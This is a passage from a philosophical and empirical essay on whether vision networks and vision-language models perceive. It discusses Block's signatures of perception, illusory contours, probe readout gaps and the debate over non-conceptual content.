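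Even if the objections succeed, the constancy test remains useful. A state that tracks a surface through changes of light is hard to describe as representing only the pixels. Constancy is therefore evidence about how distal a state's content is, though the state may need to meet other conditions to have content at all.

### Block's signatures

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) distinguishes perception from thought by arguing that perception is by nature iconic, non-conceptual and non-propositional. Non-propositional means that it lacks the logical structure of a sentence. One can think that a flower is not red, or that it is red or green, but one cannot see it that way. These features are hard to observe directly, so Block also relies on empirical signatures of perception. The table gives tests based on four of them.

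| Signature | In people | A network passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | After staring at blue, one sees the next surface as yellower | Exposure to one value pushes the response to the next input away from it |
| Rivalry | When each eye receives a different image, the two alternate in experience | Two conflicting images, held constant, dominate its states by turns |
| Pop-out | A lone red flower is easy to spot among blue ones | More distractors do not make the odd one harder to find, but do so when only a combination of features marks it out |
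| Illusory contours | One sees the edges of a shape when only its corners are marked | Edge-sensitive states respond across the gaps, and stop when the corners are turned away |

Adaptation can help distinguish what people see from what they infer. Firestone and Phillips (2023), in a review of Block's book, give the example of facial expressions. After people stare at happy faces, neutral faces look angry to them, which suggests that they see the emotion rather than infer it.

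A standard image classifier cannot adapt, because its weights are fixed and each image starts the computation afresh. Researchers can add adaptation by giving every unit a form of fatigue. If $d_t$ is the input to a unit at time $t$ and $r_t$ is its response, then

$$s_t = \alpha s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,r_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = \max(0,\ d_t - \beta s_t).$$

The fatigue $s_t$ builds up while the unit responds and fades when it stops. If $\beta = 0.5$ and a blue surface gives a "blue" unit an input of 2 and a "yellow" unit none, the blue unit's response and fatigue both settle at 1.33 after long exposure. A grey surface, which gives each unit an input of 1, then produces an aftereffect, with a response of 0.33 in the blue unit and 1 in the yellow one.

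Vinken and colleagues added fatigue of this kind to a convolutional network in 2020 and reproduced several effects of adaptation in the brain and in human judgment. Their result supports a simple explanation of adaptation. Adaptation is still not a good test of which network states are perceptual, because no state adapts in a network without fatigue, and even the units for the final labels can adapt if every unit has it.

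Rivalry raises the same problem because perception changes while the input stays constant, whereas a fixed feedforward network produces constant activations from constant input. Pop-out is difficult to test for a different reason. In people, it is identified by contrast with slower searches that require attention to one item after another, and a feedforward network has no such limit on attention. Block says that his evidence applies most clearly to actual creatures and that he is less certain about robots.

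### Edges that are not there

Illusory contours make a fairer test because a single still image can produce them. In a Kanizsa square, four discs, each missing a quarter, appear to mark the corners of a bright square, and people see its edges crossing the blank space between the discs. In *Deep convolutional networks do not perceive illusory contours* (2018), Baker and colleagues trained a network to decide whether such shapes were thin or fat, then measured which pixels influenced its decisions. Pixels along the illusory edges influence people's decisions in this kind of test, but they had no detectable influence on the network's. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) explains that the network relied instead on the orientation of the corner pieces.

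*Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) calls the claim in an earlier paper's title "too strong", because an illusory contour could be present in a network's internal states without affecting its decision. The study compared fragments arranged to suggest a complete shape with disordered fragments of the same kind, and it reports that networks trained on natural images do tend to complete the shape. But *Predictive coding feedback* points out that such comparisons are indirect. A network might represent an incomplete shape as similar to a complete one because the two share a local feature, not because it represents an edge across the gap. The paper reports that its own network, in which higher layers predict the activity of lower ones through feedback connections, does perceive illusory contours.

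The layer at which the effect occurs also matters. According to *Abutting Grating Illusion* (2022), about a third of the neurons in V2, an early visual area, respond to illusory contours. In image classifiers, later work by Biscione and Bowers found some sensitivity to closure only in the later layers, and no human-like effects of proximity, orientation or linearity. A late effect could arise because the network recognises the whole shape without representing the missing edge. Ordinary feedforward classifiers have therefore not clearly passed this test, though the evidence is stronger for the network with feedback. Researchers are still designing networks to detect such contours. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025), for example, concerns the edges people see where two offset sets of parallel lines meet.

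### Seeing an illusion or recalling it

The training data of vision-language models usually includes descriptions of the classic illusions, which makes the models' answers hard to interpret. A model that correctly calls the two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure equal may only have recognised a famous picture. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore altered 27 classic illusions so that the usual answer became false, for example by making the lines differ in length. They also made control versions without the parts that cause the illusion, such as the arrowheads. They asked 15 models two opposite questions about each image, such as whether the lines were the same and whether they were different, and counted a success only if both answers were right.

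| Model | Classic illusion (%) | Altered illusion (%) | Classic control (%) | Altered control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 percentage points when the illusions changed and by 44 when the controls did. Sun and colleagues divide the first drop by the second to get 1.97, and take values well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides vision. GPT-5 detected the change in the controls only about half the time, so memory does not account for all of its failures. The small Qwen model did badly even on the altered controls, which suggests that it had trouble detecting the difference.

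When the researchers told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy on altered size illusions rose by 64 points. They conclude that GPT-5 could see the change once the instruction suppressed its memory. But its accuracy on the original size illusions fell by 84 points. A model that merely switched its habitual answer from "same" to "different" would show a similar pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence that GPT-5 was looking more carefully.

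None of these scores shows that a model experiences anything like the human illusion. People see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal even after measuring them. To test a model for a similar effect, researchers could use unfamiliar figures, vary the length of the arrowheads and find the point at which the model classifies the two lines as equal. If the illusion affects the model's processing, that point should shift gradually as the arrowheads grow. Researchers could also run the test with a probe that estimates line length from the model's visual tokens, so that the result would not depend on how the model has learned to answer questions about illusions.

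### Human scores by other means

A network can also match human performance, or even brain activity, without processing images as people do. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, compare such a network to a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but works in a completely different way.

Their best evidence comes from experiments with planted shortcuts. Malhotra and colleagues added single pixels to photographs, placing each pixel so that its position indicated the object's category. Networks learned to classify the images by the pixels instead of the objects. Dujmović and colleagues then used similarity analysis to compare a network of this kind with neurons in a macaque's visual cortex. For some placements of the pixels, the match was as good as for a network that had first learned from a large set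 of natural photographs. Two systems can therefore have similar representational geometry even when one of them relies on the added pixels.

Networks also learn shortcuts that researchers have not planted. One network classified an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, with 63.9 per cent confidence, whereas people say "cat". Networks that do use shape tend to rely on local pieces of the outline. They recognise a silhouette more easily when its parts are rearranged than when its contour is jagged, whereas people find the jagged version easier. Bowers and colleagues suspect that networks lack perceptual constancies for the same reason, which is that training favours the simplest regularity that works.

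One reply is that these failures come from the training rather than from networks as such. Changing the training images can make networks rely more on shape, and CLIP, which learned from 400 million images, makes errors more like people's than earlier networks do. Bowers and colleagues accept this but say a large gap remains. The work on colour constancy supports the reply more strongly, because Flachot and colleagues varied the light so much that tracking it would not have produced the right labels. In that case, the simplest regularity that does produce them may be a property of the surface.

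Another reply is that Bowers and colleagues criticise networks as models of human vision. A network could represent surfaces or edges in a way that no animal does, just as a digital clock tells the time despite being a poor model of a mechanical one. But the pixel experiment is a problem whether or not networks are treated as models of human vision, because a network that classifies photographs by a planted dot does not need to represent the object in them.

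### What a missing mark shows

A network that lacks one of the human signatures may lack perception or may perceive differently. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer, whom Adams and Maher quote, observed that the processes that produce constancy also cause many illusions. Both result from assumptions that are usually true. If so, a system that achieves constancy with different assumptions should have different illusions. For example, the depth network should make mistakes about hanging objects, and a stray "@@" disrupts Claude 3.5 Haiku's tracking of its position in a line.

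This suggests testing for constancy before testing for human illusions. If a network's states track an object's size as its distance changes but are unaffected by the Müller-Lyer figure, the network probably estimates size from other cues. If they track only the size of the image, the missing illusion adds little, because the network has already failed the constancy test. The colour experiments include a case like the first. Flachot and colleagues found that their simplest network arranged surface colours along the three dimensions of human colour vision, while networks of another design did not, although they also had high colour constancy.

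Illusory contours deserve somewhat more weight than signatures of perception known only in people, because researchers have found that other mammals, birds and insects see them too. Such different animals may share the effect because completing edges helps them find partly hidden objects. But learning to label well-lit photographs may not require a network to complete edges, so its failure to show the effect could reflect its training more than its capacity to perceive.

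### Objections to a border drawn by format

Block takes his signatures to indicate a more fundamental feature of perception, its iconic format. Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, objects that iconic, non-conceptual states also occur outside perception. For example, a long-tailed hummingbird seems to track when a flower half a kilometre away has refilled with nectar by combining the flower's refill rate with the time since the bird's last visit. The bird's representations of both quantities can be analogue, although it cannot currently perceive the nectar. Mental images are another example. Block replies that perception is iconic by nature, whereas thought only sometimes uses iconic representations. Beck answers that this does not help us classify a particular iconic state, since such states occur both within and outside perception.

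Gross doubts that we always represent perceived categories, such as faces, iconically, and he extends this doubt to speech sounds. Speech sounds show adaptation, which Block takes as evidence that we perceive them. But later stages of language processing may require information only about which sound occurred, not about how close it was to similar sounds. Block could reply that a graded perceptual state comes first and an all-or-nothing state follows it outside perception, but Gross notes that this would need separate evidence. Firestone and Phillips add that people seem to perceive causes and even possibilities, which are hard to depict. These objections add to Quilty-Dunn's case against using iconic format as the mark of perception.

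Beck prefers to separate perception from cognition by dependence on the stimulus. Seeing stops when light no longer reaches the eye, while thinking and imagining can continue. Applied directly to a feedforward classifier, this criterion counts too much as perception, because every state, even the final label, depends on the current image. It also fits language models badly, since the vectors computed from a picture stay in the model's memory after the picture is gone.

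Beck and Casey O'Callaghan have developed a version that may suit networks better. It classifies capacities, and a capacity can be both perceptual and cognitive. A capacity is perceptual if a system can exercise it in a way that depends on a stimulus, and cognitive if the system can also exercise it without one. For a vision-language model, researchers could find a direction in the activations that encodes the colour of an object in a picture, then check whether the same direction is active when the model only reads about that colour. If it is active in both cases, the capacity is both perceptual and cognitive. If it is active only with a picture, it is a better candidate for something purely sensory, provided it tracks the object's surface and not just the light.

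## What vision-language models encode but do not say

A vision-language model's activations can contain the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong, as they sometimes did with the three-legged ostrich. To measure how often this happens, researchers put the same multiple-choice questions to the model and to a probe on its activations. In a typical test, a point in the first of two images carries the label "Ref" and four points in the second carry the labels A to D. The model has to name the point that matches Ref, and the probe has to pick the right letter from the model's activations. The readout gap is the probe's accuracy minus the model's,

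$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = t_i] - \mathbf{1}[a_i = t_i]\Big),$$

where $t_i$ is the right option for question $i$, $a_i$ is the model's answer and $\hat a_i$ is the probe's. Questions that both get right cancel out. The gap therefore equals the share of questions that only the probe gets right, minus the share that only the model gets right.

### Encoders that outperform the models built on them

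*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with direct readouts of their vision encoders on six tasks, including judging depth, matching points between images and matching pictures by art style. The models did much worse than the readouts, and often little better than guessing.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu and colleagues tested whether visual information decays on its way through the language model by training probes at every layer. The probes' accuracy stayed similar to the encoder's throughout. To test whether badly worded questions were at fault, they trained up to ten extra input vectors to serve as a better prompt, which produced small gains that levelled off after one to five vectors. They also retrained the encoder, the connecting module and the language model separately, and retraining the language model helped most. They conclude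 that the language model underuses the visual information it receives and relies instead on patterns it learned from text. The retraining result fits this conclusion, but the language model is also usually by far the largest of the three parts, so it has the most room to learn a new task.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined the vectors that carry visual information to the answer. An attention head mixes these vectors, called values, in proportions that depend on how well the current position's query $q$ matches each position's key $k_j$,

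$$\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. If the image comes before the question, its values are the same whatever the question is, because no position can attend to a later one.

The researchers tested these values in three models on tasks such as outlining objects and matching parts of different objects. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the best values matched 46.1 per cent of parts correctly, compared with 36.9 per cent for the vectors that entered the language model. So the language model adds to the visual information before it answers. Performance at outlining objects peaked around layers 14 and 15, then fell steeply. These scores come from the best of all the heads and layers, so they somewhat overstate how well the values perform in general.

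Liu and colleagues also compared the values with the model's answers, question by question. The last column of the table shows the readout gap calculated from their figures.

| Task | Model right (%) | Only values right (%) | Only model right (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 53.8 | 33.3 | 6.0 | 27.3 |
| Visual similarity | 79.3 | 18.5 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| Matching parts | 36.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

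They emphasise that the values were right and the model was wrong on 33.3 per cent of art-style questions. But these questions have only two options, so random guessing would be right on half of the 46.2 per cent that the model got wrong, or 23.1 per cent of all the art-style questions. The gap of 27.3 points is a fairer measure, because random guessing would also be wrong on many questions that the model got right.

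Answering from the values was also an easier task. For art style, the researchers averaged the values for each picture and chose the option most similar to the reference. They had built the meaning of the question into this procedure, whereas the model had to work out from the words that it should compare styles.

### Gaps that come from the measurement

Zhang's experiment with copied shapes shows how much such an advantage can matter. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41 per cent of the questions about squiggles correctly, while the readout that in effect measured pixel identity was right every time. The experimenter had also told that readout where to look. Zhang therefore trained an input-matched probe with access only to the position where the model produces its answer. It reached 64 per cent, which reduced the gap with the model's own answers from 59 points to 23.

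The contrast is even sharper for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B. *VLMs Need Words* (2026), which links the gap to a lack of names for the shapes, used a privileged readout on this model. Zhang reports that the readout scored 74.2 per cent and the model 29.0. In Zhang's own version of the task, which used a different answer format, the input-matched probe scored 36 per cent and the model 31.

A gap can also arise from a model's preference for certain letters. Imagine a model that adds 2 to the score of "A" on every question and 1 to the score of the right letter. It always answers "A" and is right a quarter of the time, although its scores identify the right letter perfectly once someone subtracts 2 from "A". A probe could learn to make this correction and would seem to reveal hidden knowledge. To rule this out, Zhang calibrated the output by fitting

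$$p(c) \propto \exp\Big(b_c + \sum_j w_{cj}\,\ell_j\Big)$$

on separate questions, where $\ell_j$ is the model's log-probability for letter $j$. Calibration left a gap of 21.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on the squiggles and 6.0 points for the 2B model.

A probe might score well without using the picture, so *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) compares spatial-reasoning probes with versions given altered images and with probes trained on shuffled labels. When Zhang replaced both images with plain grey, the probe at the answer position never exceeded 31.5 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. However, on photographs of the same surface from two viewpoints, the privileged readout scored 80.4 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B and still scored 78.0 per cent when only the drawn markers remained. Matching points probably lie in similar places in the two views, so the markers' positions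 revealed much of the answer. Zhang used images without markers for the later comparisons.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) put bounds on how far an imperfect probe could mislead them. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to check whether its visual tokens contained evidence of both the object and the correct attribute. By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's.

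To get a lower bound, they made the evidence harder to detect, as one might by blurring the object, and ran the probe again. If $\mu$ is the true share of errors in which the evidence was present, then

$$\mu \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after blurring})},$$

with both probabilities taken over the model's errors. Suppose the probe finds nothing in 16 per cent of errors, and in 70 per cent once the objects are blurred. If it finds nothing at least 70 per cent of the time when evidence is truly absent, then absent evidence can account for at most 0.16/0.70, or 23 per cent, of the errors. The real lower bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen. They depend on the assumption that truly missing evidence is at least as easy for the probe to recognise as blurred evidence.

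This probe also received the object's location, which the model had to find. Some of the "unused" evidence may therefore belong to objects the model failed to locate. Veikherman and colleagues count failing to locate an object as failing to use the evidence, and one of their results gives this some support. Increasing the model's attention to the right region corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not.

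### Where the match is lost

With these precautions, Zhang compared the copied shapes with two kinds of photograph. In one, the matching points lay on the same surface seen from different viewpoints. In the other, they lay on corresponding parts of different objects, such as the ears of two cats. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, and its last column shows how much more the privileged readout recovered from the visual tokens than the probe did at the answer position.

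| Task | Model right (%) | Probe at answer position (%) | Gap after calibration (points) | Visual tokens minus probe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied shapes | 41 | 64 | +21.3 | +36.0 |
| Same surface | 77.0 | 80.4 | +2.6 | +5.8 |
| Parts of different objects | 43.8 | 43.3 | −2.7 | +16.3 |

For copied shapes, the result of the model's image comparison reaches the position that produces the answer, but the answer often doesn't reflect it. For parts of different objects, the result never reaches that position, so there is no gap there between what the model encodes and what it says. The visual tokens contain information that would help match the parts, but the model makes little use of it. Zhang found the same pattern in InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B. What looks like a single readout gap can therefore be two different failures.

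To find out whether the output depends on the match at the answer position, Zhang edited the vector $h$ there. If $P$ projects onto the three dimensions the probe relies on and $m$ is the average vector, the edit is

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,P(h - m).$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the information, and setting it to 2 or 4 amplifies it. These edits changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points in both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B.

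Zhang concludes that the decoded match does not feed into the output. This is probably right, but it doesn't explain why the model fails on copied shapes. The edits had no effect on photographs of the same surface either, yet Qwen answered 77 per cent of those questions correctly, so it must reach its correct answers by another route. The position Zhang edited also had limited influence on the output. Even a strong push towards a different letter changed only 2.8 to 3.8 per cent of the answers about copied shapes, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for random pushes of the same size.

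*Encoded but Disconnected* also found that patching such states rarely changed the answer. It reports one exception, an attention head in InternVL3 that affected answers, although a different part of the model encoded them.

### The heads that compare two images

The encoder never compares the two images, so Zhang looked for the attention heads that do by scoring every head on how strongly each candidate's tokens attended to the matching region of the first image. The scores identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B.

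Blocking these heads' attention to the first image lowers accuracy, but the result is hard to interpret for Qwen because blocking pushed the lengths of the activations outside their normal range on about half of the questions. Accuracy fell by only 3.1 points on the other questions. Zhang therefore tried a gentler intervention, which kept the total attention to the first image constant but spread it evenly or shuffled it. This lowered accuracy by 15 to 32 points on copied shapes and on views of the same surface, and the drop was about as large on questions whose activations stayed in the normal range. The same intervention on other sets of heads lowered accuracy by at most 6.8 points.

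The intervention had little effect on parts of different objects, because these heads barely distinguished the right candidate from the wrong ones. In Qwen, the right candidate attended to the marked region about ten times as much as the wrong ones did when the shapes were copies, 1.9 times as much when they were views of the same surface, and 1.3 times as much when they were parts of different objects.

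Zhang then trained only the query and key weights of these heads on 2,000 questions about parts. On new questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 43.0 to 71.2 per cent and InternVL's from 35.4 to 60.5 per cent. Queries and keys determine which positions attend to which, so the improvement suggests that the visual tokens already contained most of the necessary information. The improvement is weaker evidence that these particular heads matter, because training the same number of random heads in the same layers raised Qwen's accuracy to 67.7 per cent and InternVL's to 58.4 per cent.

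Better evidence comes from adapters, small sets of added weights, that Zhang trained across all layers. These raised accuracy further, to 79.2 per cent in Qwen and 72.8 per cent in InternVL. Zhang then copied only the comparison heads' new attention patterns into the original models. This recovered between a fifth and a half of the improvement, while copying the patterns of random heads recovered almost none. The training could have changed any part of the attention mechanism, so this result shows that it changed the comparison heads in a useful way, though other changes also contributed to the improvement.

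### Words that change the visual tokens

In many experiments the image comes before the question, so the question cannot affect the visual tokens. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the text first. Their images showed a few coloured shapes, and the text could be a question such as what was above the green square. They then used a probe to predict from a shape's visual tokens whether the question was about that shape. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the probe's accuracy started near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle or late ones. It stayed at chance in every layer when the text was empty or only described the shapes.

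The researchers then computed the average difference between a shape's tokens when the question was about that shape and when it was not. After a question about how many green shapes there were, adding this difference to the tokens of a blue cross could change the answer from 1 to 2. Such edits succeeded about 60 per cent of the time for counting and almost always for yes-or-no and spatial questions. A difference computed from one task usually worked in the others, and those computed from drawings also worked on photographs.

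The prompt also changed how strongly the tokens encoded an object's properties. A prompt to focus on shape strengthened the direction for the object's shape much more than the direction for its colour, and a prompt to focus on colour did the reverse. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens partway through the network, the model became less confident in the right answer, so the later changes to those tokens contribute to the model's answer.

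Text can improve or degrade a model's visual information, depending on whether it describes the image correctly. Liu and colleagues put a description of the scene before photographs of a motorway at night and measured how well the model's internal values outlined objects. The score rose from 63.4 without a description to 68.2 with a correct one, and fell to 62.1 when the description was of a city street by day.

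None of this makes the visual tokens linguistic. Someone told to look for red things may process them differently, but she still sees a colour, not a word. The mark that Song and colleagues found is still a poor candidate for sensory content, because it indicates that the question is about a certain shape, which is not a visible property of that shape. The directions for colour and shape are better candidates, because the researchers derived them from images without any preceding text and the prompts only changed their strength.

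Visual training seems to have less effect on how models process text. Singh and colleagues call a model weakly multimodal if it can answer questions about images, and strongly multimodal if it also forms vision-like representations of text when these would help. The models they tested on programs that draw shapes were only weakly multimodal. Even with worked examples or written reasoning, the models were much less accurate when given the programs than when given the finished drawings. By Beck and O'Callaghan's criterion, a capacity that a model can exercise only when given a picture is a good candidate for a purely perceptual one. But the programs listed the lines in random order, so the models may have failed to piece the lines together, a step that comes before a visual representation would be useful.

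### Separate from the answer and still in use

A readout gap, in which a model's internal state disagrees with its answers, is evidence that the two are separate. A wide gap also suggests that the state has little influence on those answers. Dretske's link to thought, Tye's poised content and Harding's use condition all require influence as well as separation. The match that Zhang decoded at the answer position is separate from the output, but the edits provide no evidence that it influences anything.

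There is stronger evidence that models use the information in visual tokens. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPID*, found directions in these tokens that text tokens hardly use, and amplified the visual tokens along them. Across 22 models and 14 benchmarks, accuracy rose by a relative average of 7.63 per cent, which would take a model from 50 per cent to about 54. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of an image even when the answer is wrong, and that highlighting this part improves accuracy without any training. Both interventions act on the visual information before the model has determined its answer, which may be why they succeed where edits at the answer position fail.

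The information on matching parts of different objects is a less clear case. The models could use it after Zhang retrained a few heads, so it was available in some sense beforehand. Whether it was already poised depends on whether that term covers effects that require further learning. A beginner at birdwatching can see the white bar on a wing before she learns that it distinguishes two species. We say she saw it all along because she could already have pointed to it or drawn it. The equivalent evidence for a network would be that the same information affected other outputs before the retraining, such as its descriptions of how an animal is standing.

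The three-legged ostrich would allow a test of this kind. With the picture first in the prompt, researchers could edit the visual tokens so that a probe for leg count gives two instead of three, while other probes' results stay the same. They could then ask the model how many legs the ostrich has, and whether the picture matches a second one of an ordinary ostrich. If the edit left the first answer at "2" but changed the second, the encoded leg count would be separate from the number the model gives, and the model would still be using it.

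## Non-conceptual content and the role of names

When a Qwen model encodes an ostrich's three legs but answers "2", its internal state differs from its answer. The state may still depend on concepts, because the model has the word "three" and can do sums with it. A better candidate for non-conceptual content would be a state that represents something the model has no concept for, such as the exact outline of a random squiggle.

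Gareth Evans introduced the notion of non-conceptual content into analytic philosophy in 1982. A description of what somebody believes should normally use only concepts she has. If a driver believes that her car is in the driveway, it would be wrong to state her belief in terms of particle physics, even if that described the same situation, because she doesn't think of it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this rule to the ideas that the description must be faithful to how the subject takes the world to be, and that how she takes it to be depends on her concepts. Defenders of non-conceptual content accept the first idea but reject the second, at least for perception.

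Evans seems to have held that perceptual information is unconscious until it reaches a system that reasons and applies concepts. Christopher Peacocke applied the notion of non-conceptual content to conscious experience and gave the most developed account of it. He specifies this content by stating, for every point a perceiver can discriminate, located relative to her body, whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. Her experience is correct if the space around her is filled in one of the ways that fit this specification. Her experience can have this "scenario content" even if she lacks the concept of saturation.

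Scenario content cannot distinguish seeing a square tilted by 45 degrees as a tilted square from seeing it as an upright diamond, because every point has the same values in both cases. Peacocke therefore adds a second layer of content, which includes properties such as symmetry about the sides or about the corners. The perceiver need not have the concept of symmetry either. Tye handles the example without a second layer by holding that the experience also represents the figure as tilted in one case and as upright in the other.

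### States and contents

Richard Heck pointed out in 2000 that "non-conceptualism" refers to two different claims. The state claim is that a subject can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to specify its content. The content claim is that perception has a different kind of content from belief, because concepts are not constituents of perceptual content. The first claim doesn't obviously imply the second, since the content of a perceptual state could be made up of concepts that the subject lacks.

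Some philosophers nevertheless think the two claims are either both true or both false. José Luis Bermúdez asks why beliefs would require concepts and perceptions would not, if both had the same kind of content. Josefa Toribio argues that a faithful description of a creature's state cannot use concepts the creature lacks, so a creature without concepts cannot have conceptual content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these arguments as persuasive, though it also cites a reply by Laura Duhau. Robert Stalnaker separates the claims in another way, by identifying all content, including that of belief, with sets of possible worlds. On this view, no content has concepts as constituents, so only the state claim can distinguish perception from belief.

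Separating the state claim from the content claim is useful when studying networks because they require different experiments. The state claim requires evidence that a state occurs in a network that lacks the relevant concept, while the content claim requires evidence about how the state is structured and how later layers use it.

### Grain, richness and creatures without language

Evans doubted that we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. Suppose someone sees two colour chips, red<sub>27</sub> and red<sub>29</sub>, and notices that they differ. She may judge correctly that both are red, but she has no concept that applies to only one of them. Her experience is more specific than her concepts, so she can experience a shade without having a concept of it.

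This argument is less straightforward for a language model. Web designers write colours as six-digit codes, which name all $256^3$ (about 16.8 million) colours an ordinary pixel can have. A model that had learned to apply these codes accurately would have a word for every shade in its input. A code would not count if the model could only copy it from a web page, so the test is to show the model patches of colour and compare the errors in its codes with the colour differences that can be detected in its activations.

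The argument from richness says that perception conveys more than a thought does. Dretske described the contrast in terms of information. A state carries the information that something is a star in digital form if it carries no further information about that thing, except what follows from its being a star. It carries the information in analogue form if it always carries something more, as a photograph of a star also shows its size and tilt. If $h$ is a state, $F$ the category of a shape and $S$ its other visible properties, the digital case requires

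$$I(h; S \mid F) = 0.$$

If this test were applied to a whole activation vector, nearly every state would count as analogue, because almost any vector inside a network, including the vectors for words, carries some additional information. The test is more informative when applied to the part of the vector that later layers use, such as a single direction. If the value along a direction for "star" were the same for large and small stars, and for upright and tilted ones, that direction would carry the category digitally, even though the rest of the vector did not.

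Peacocke came to regard animals and infants as the best reason to believe in non-conceptual content. A dog and its owner may both see a brown tree against green grass. If the dog lacks the concepts needed to describe the scene, its perception represents the scene without them. To the extent that the owner's perception is like the dog's, it also represents the scene without those concepts.

A vision encoder looks like the network counterpart of the dog. A frozen encoder attached to two language models, one with the word "ostrich" and one without, produces the same output for a photograph in both systems, so its states don't require the word. But many encoders, such as CLIP, learned from captioned pictures, so words shaped their states during training. An encoder trained only on images would be a closer counterpart.

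The argument also depends on what it takes to have a concept. If having the concept of a tree only requires telling trees from other things and responding to them suitably, then the dog has it, and any evidence that a network represents trees is also evidence that the network has the concept. Philosophers who deny that animals have such concepts require more, such as the ability to justify a judgment or combine the concept freely with others.

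### "That shade"

John McDowell accepts that experience is very specific but denies that it exceeds what our concepts can capture. Someone looking at a colour chip can think of its colour as "that shade". This demonstrative concept is exactly as specific as her experience, because the chip determines which shade she means.

Sean Kelly replied that a concept must be usable more than once. To have a concept of a shade, a person must be able to recognise the shade when they see it again, and people often can't. They can see that two chips side by side differ in colour, yet fail to tell which of them they saw a moment earlier. Diana Raffman had collected evidence that people remember colours less finely than they perceive them. If so, people perceive many shades for which they cannot form even a demonstrative concept that meets Kelly's condition.

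Among McDowell's defenders, Bill Brewer suggested revising the condition, and Philippe Chuard argued that no version of it is necessary for having a demonstrative concept. In a second objection, which does not rely on memory, Heck argued that having the experience explains how someone can think "that shade", so the experience cannot depend on the thought. Brewer answers that the experience consists partly in having the demonstrative thought, rather than causing it. Even if McDowell's reply succeeded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would only remove an argument for non-conceptual content. To show that experience is conceptual, he would also need to show that people could not have it without the concepts.

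Kelly's condition translates directly into an experiment. Let $\delta_{\text{enc}}$ be the smallest difference between two shades that a network's activations reliably register, and $\delta_{\text{rec}}$ the smallest difference at which the network can reliably say whether a later sample is the same shade as an earlier one. If

$$\delta_{\text{enc}} < \delta_{\text{rec}},$$

the network encodes shades that it cannot re-identify. For example, a probe might distinguish hues 3 degrees apart on the colour wheel while the model's answers confused any two hues within 10 degrees.

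A network would fail to match the two samples for a different reason than a person does. A person's memory of the first chip fades, but a transformer keeps the vectors for an earlier image as long as that image remains in its input. If it still can't match the samples, it has failed either to compare them or to use the result.

### Three tests for having a concept

On the least demanding linguistic view, a network has a concept of something if it has a word for it and applies the word correctly. A researcher can test this by asking the model to name the thing, or by applying the logit lens to the visual tokens to see whether the name emerges inside the model even when the question does not ask for it. This view makes concepts depend on vocabulary, which is doubtful even for people, since someone can recognise a neighbour's walk without having a word for it.

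The second view requires re-identification, and the third is Evans's generality constraint. Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is tired must also be able to think that Anna is tired and that Ben is tall. She uses two separable abilities, one to think of a person and one to think of a property, and can combine each with any suitable counterpart. Researchers could test a network for this by finding a state that represents one object's property, transferring it to other objects, and checking whether the network's answers to several kinds of question change accordingly.

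Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned similar requirements from Jerry Fodor into four tests for image networks. Their pictures belonged to 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either a clean or a fuzzy edge. The first test checks whether changing a property, such as the shape, changes the label as it should. The second checks whether a probe for "ring" also works on classes it was not trained on, which is close to re-identification. The third deletes one property from the activations and checks that the others survive, leaving an empty slot that something else could fill. The fourth checks whether deleting a property harms exactly the labels that depend on it.

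The networks largely passed the first three tests but failed the fourth. The deletion method may explain the failure, because it removes only what a linear probe can find, and Lovering and Pavlick expect newer methods to give different results. The failure matters because the third test is easy to pass without concepts. In a grid of pixels, any cell can have any colour whatever the others have, but nobody would say the grid has a concept of red. Evans's constraint concerns abilities that a thinker exercises, so the separable parts must also have the right effect on what the network does.

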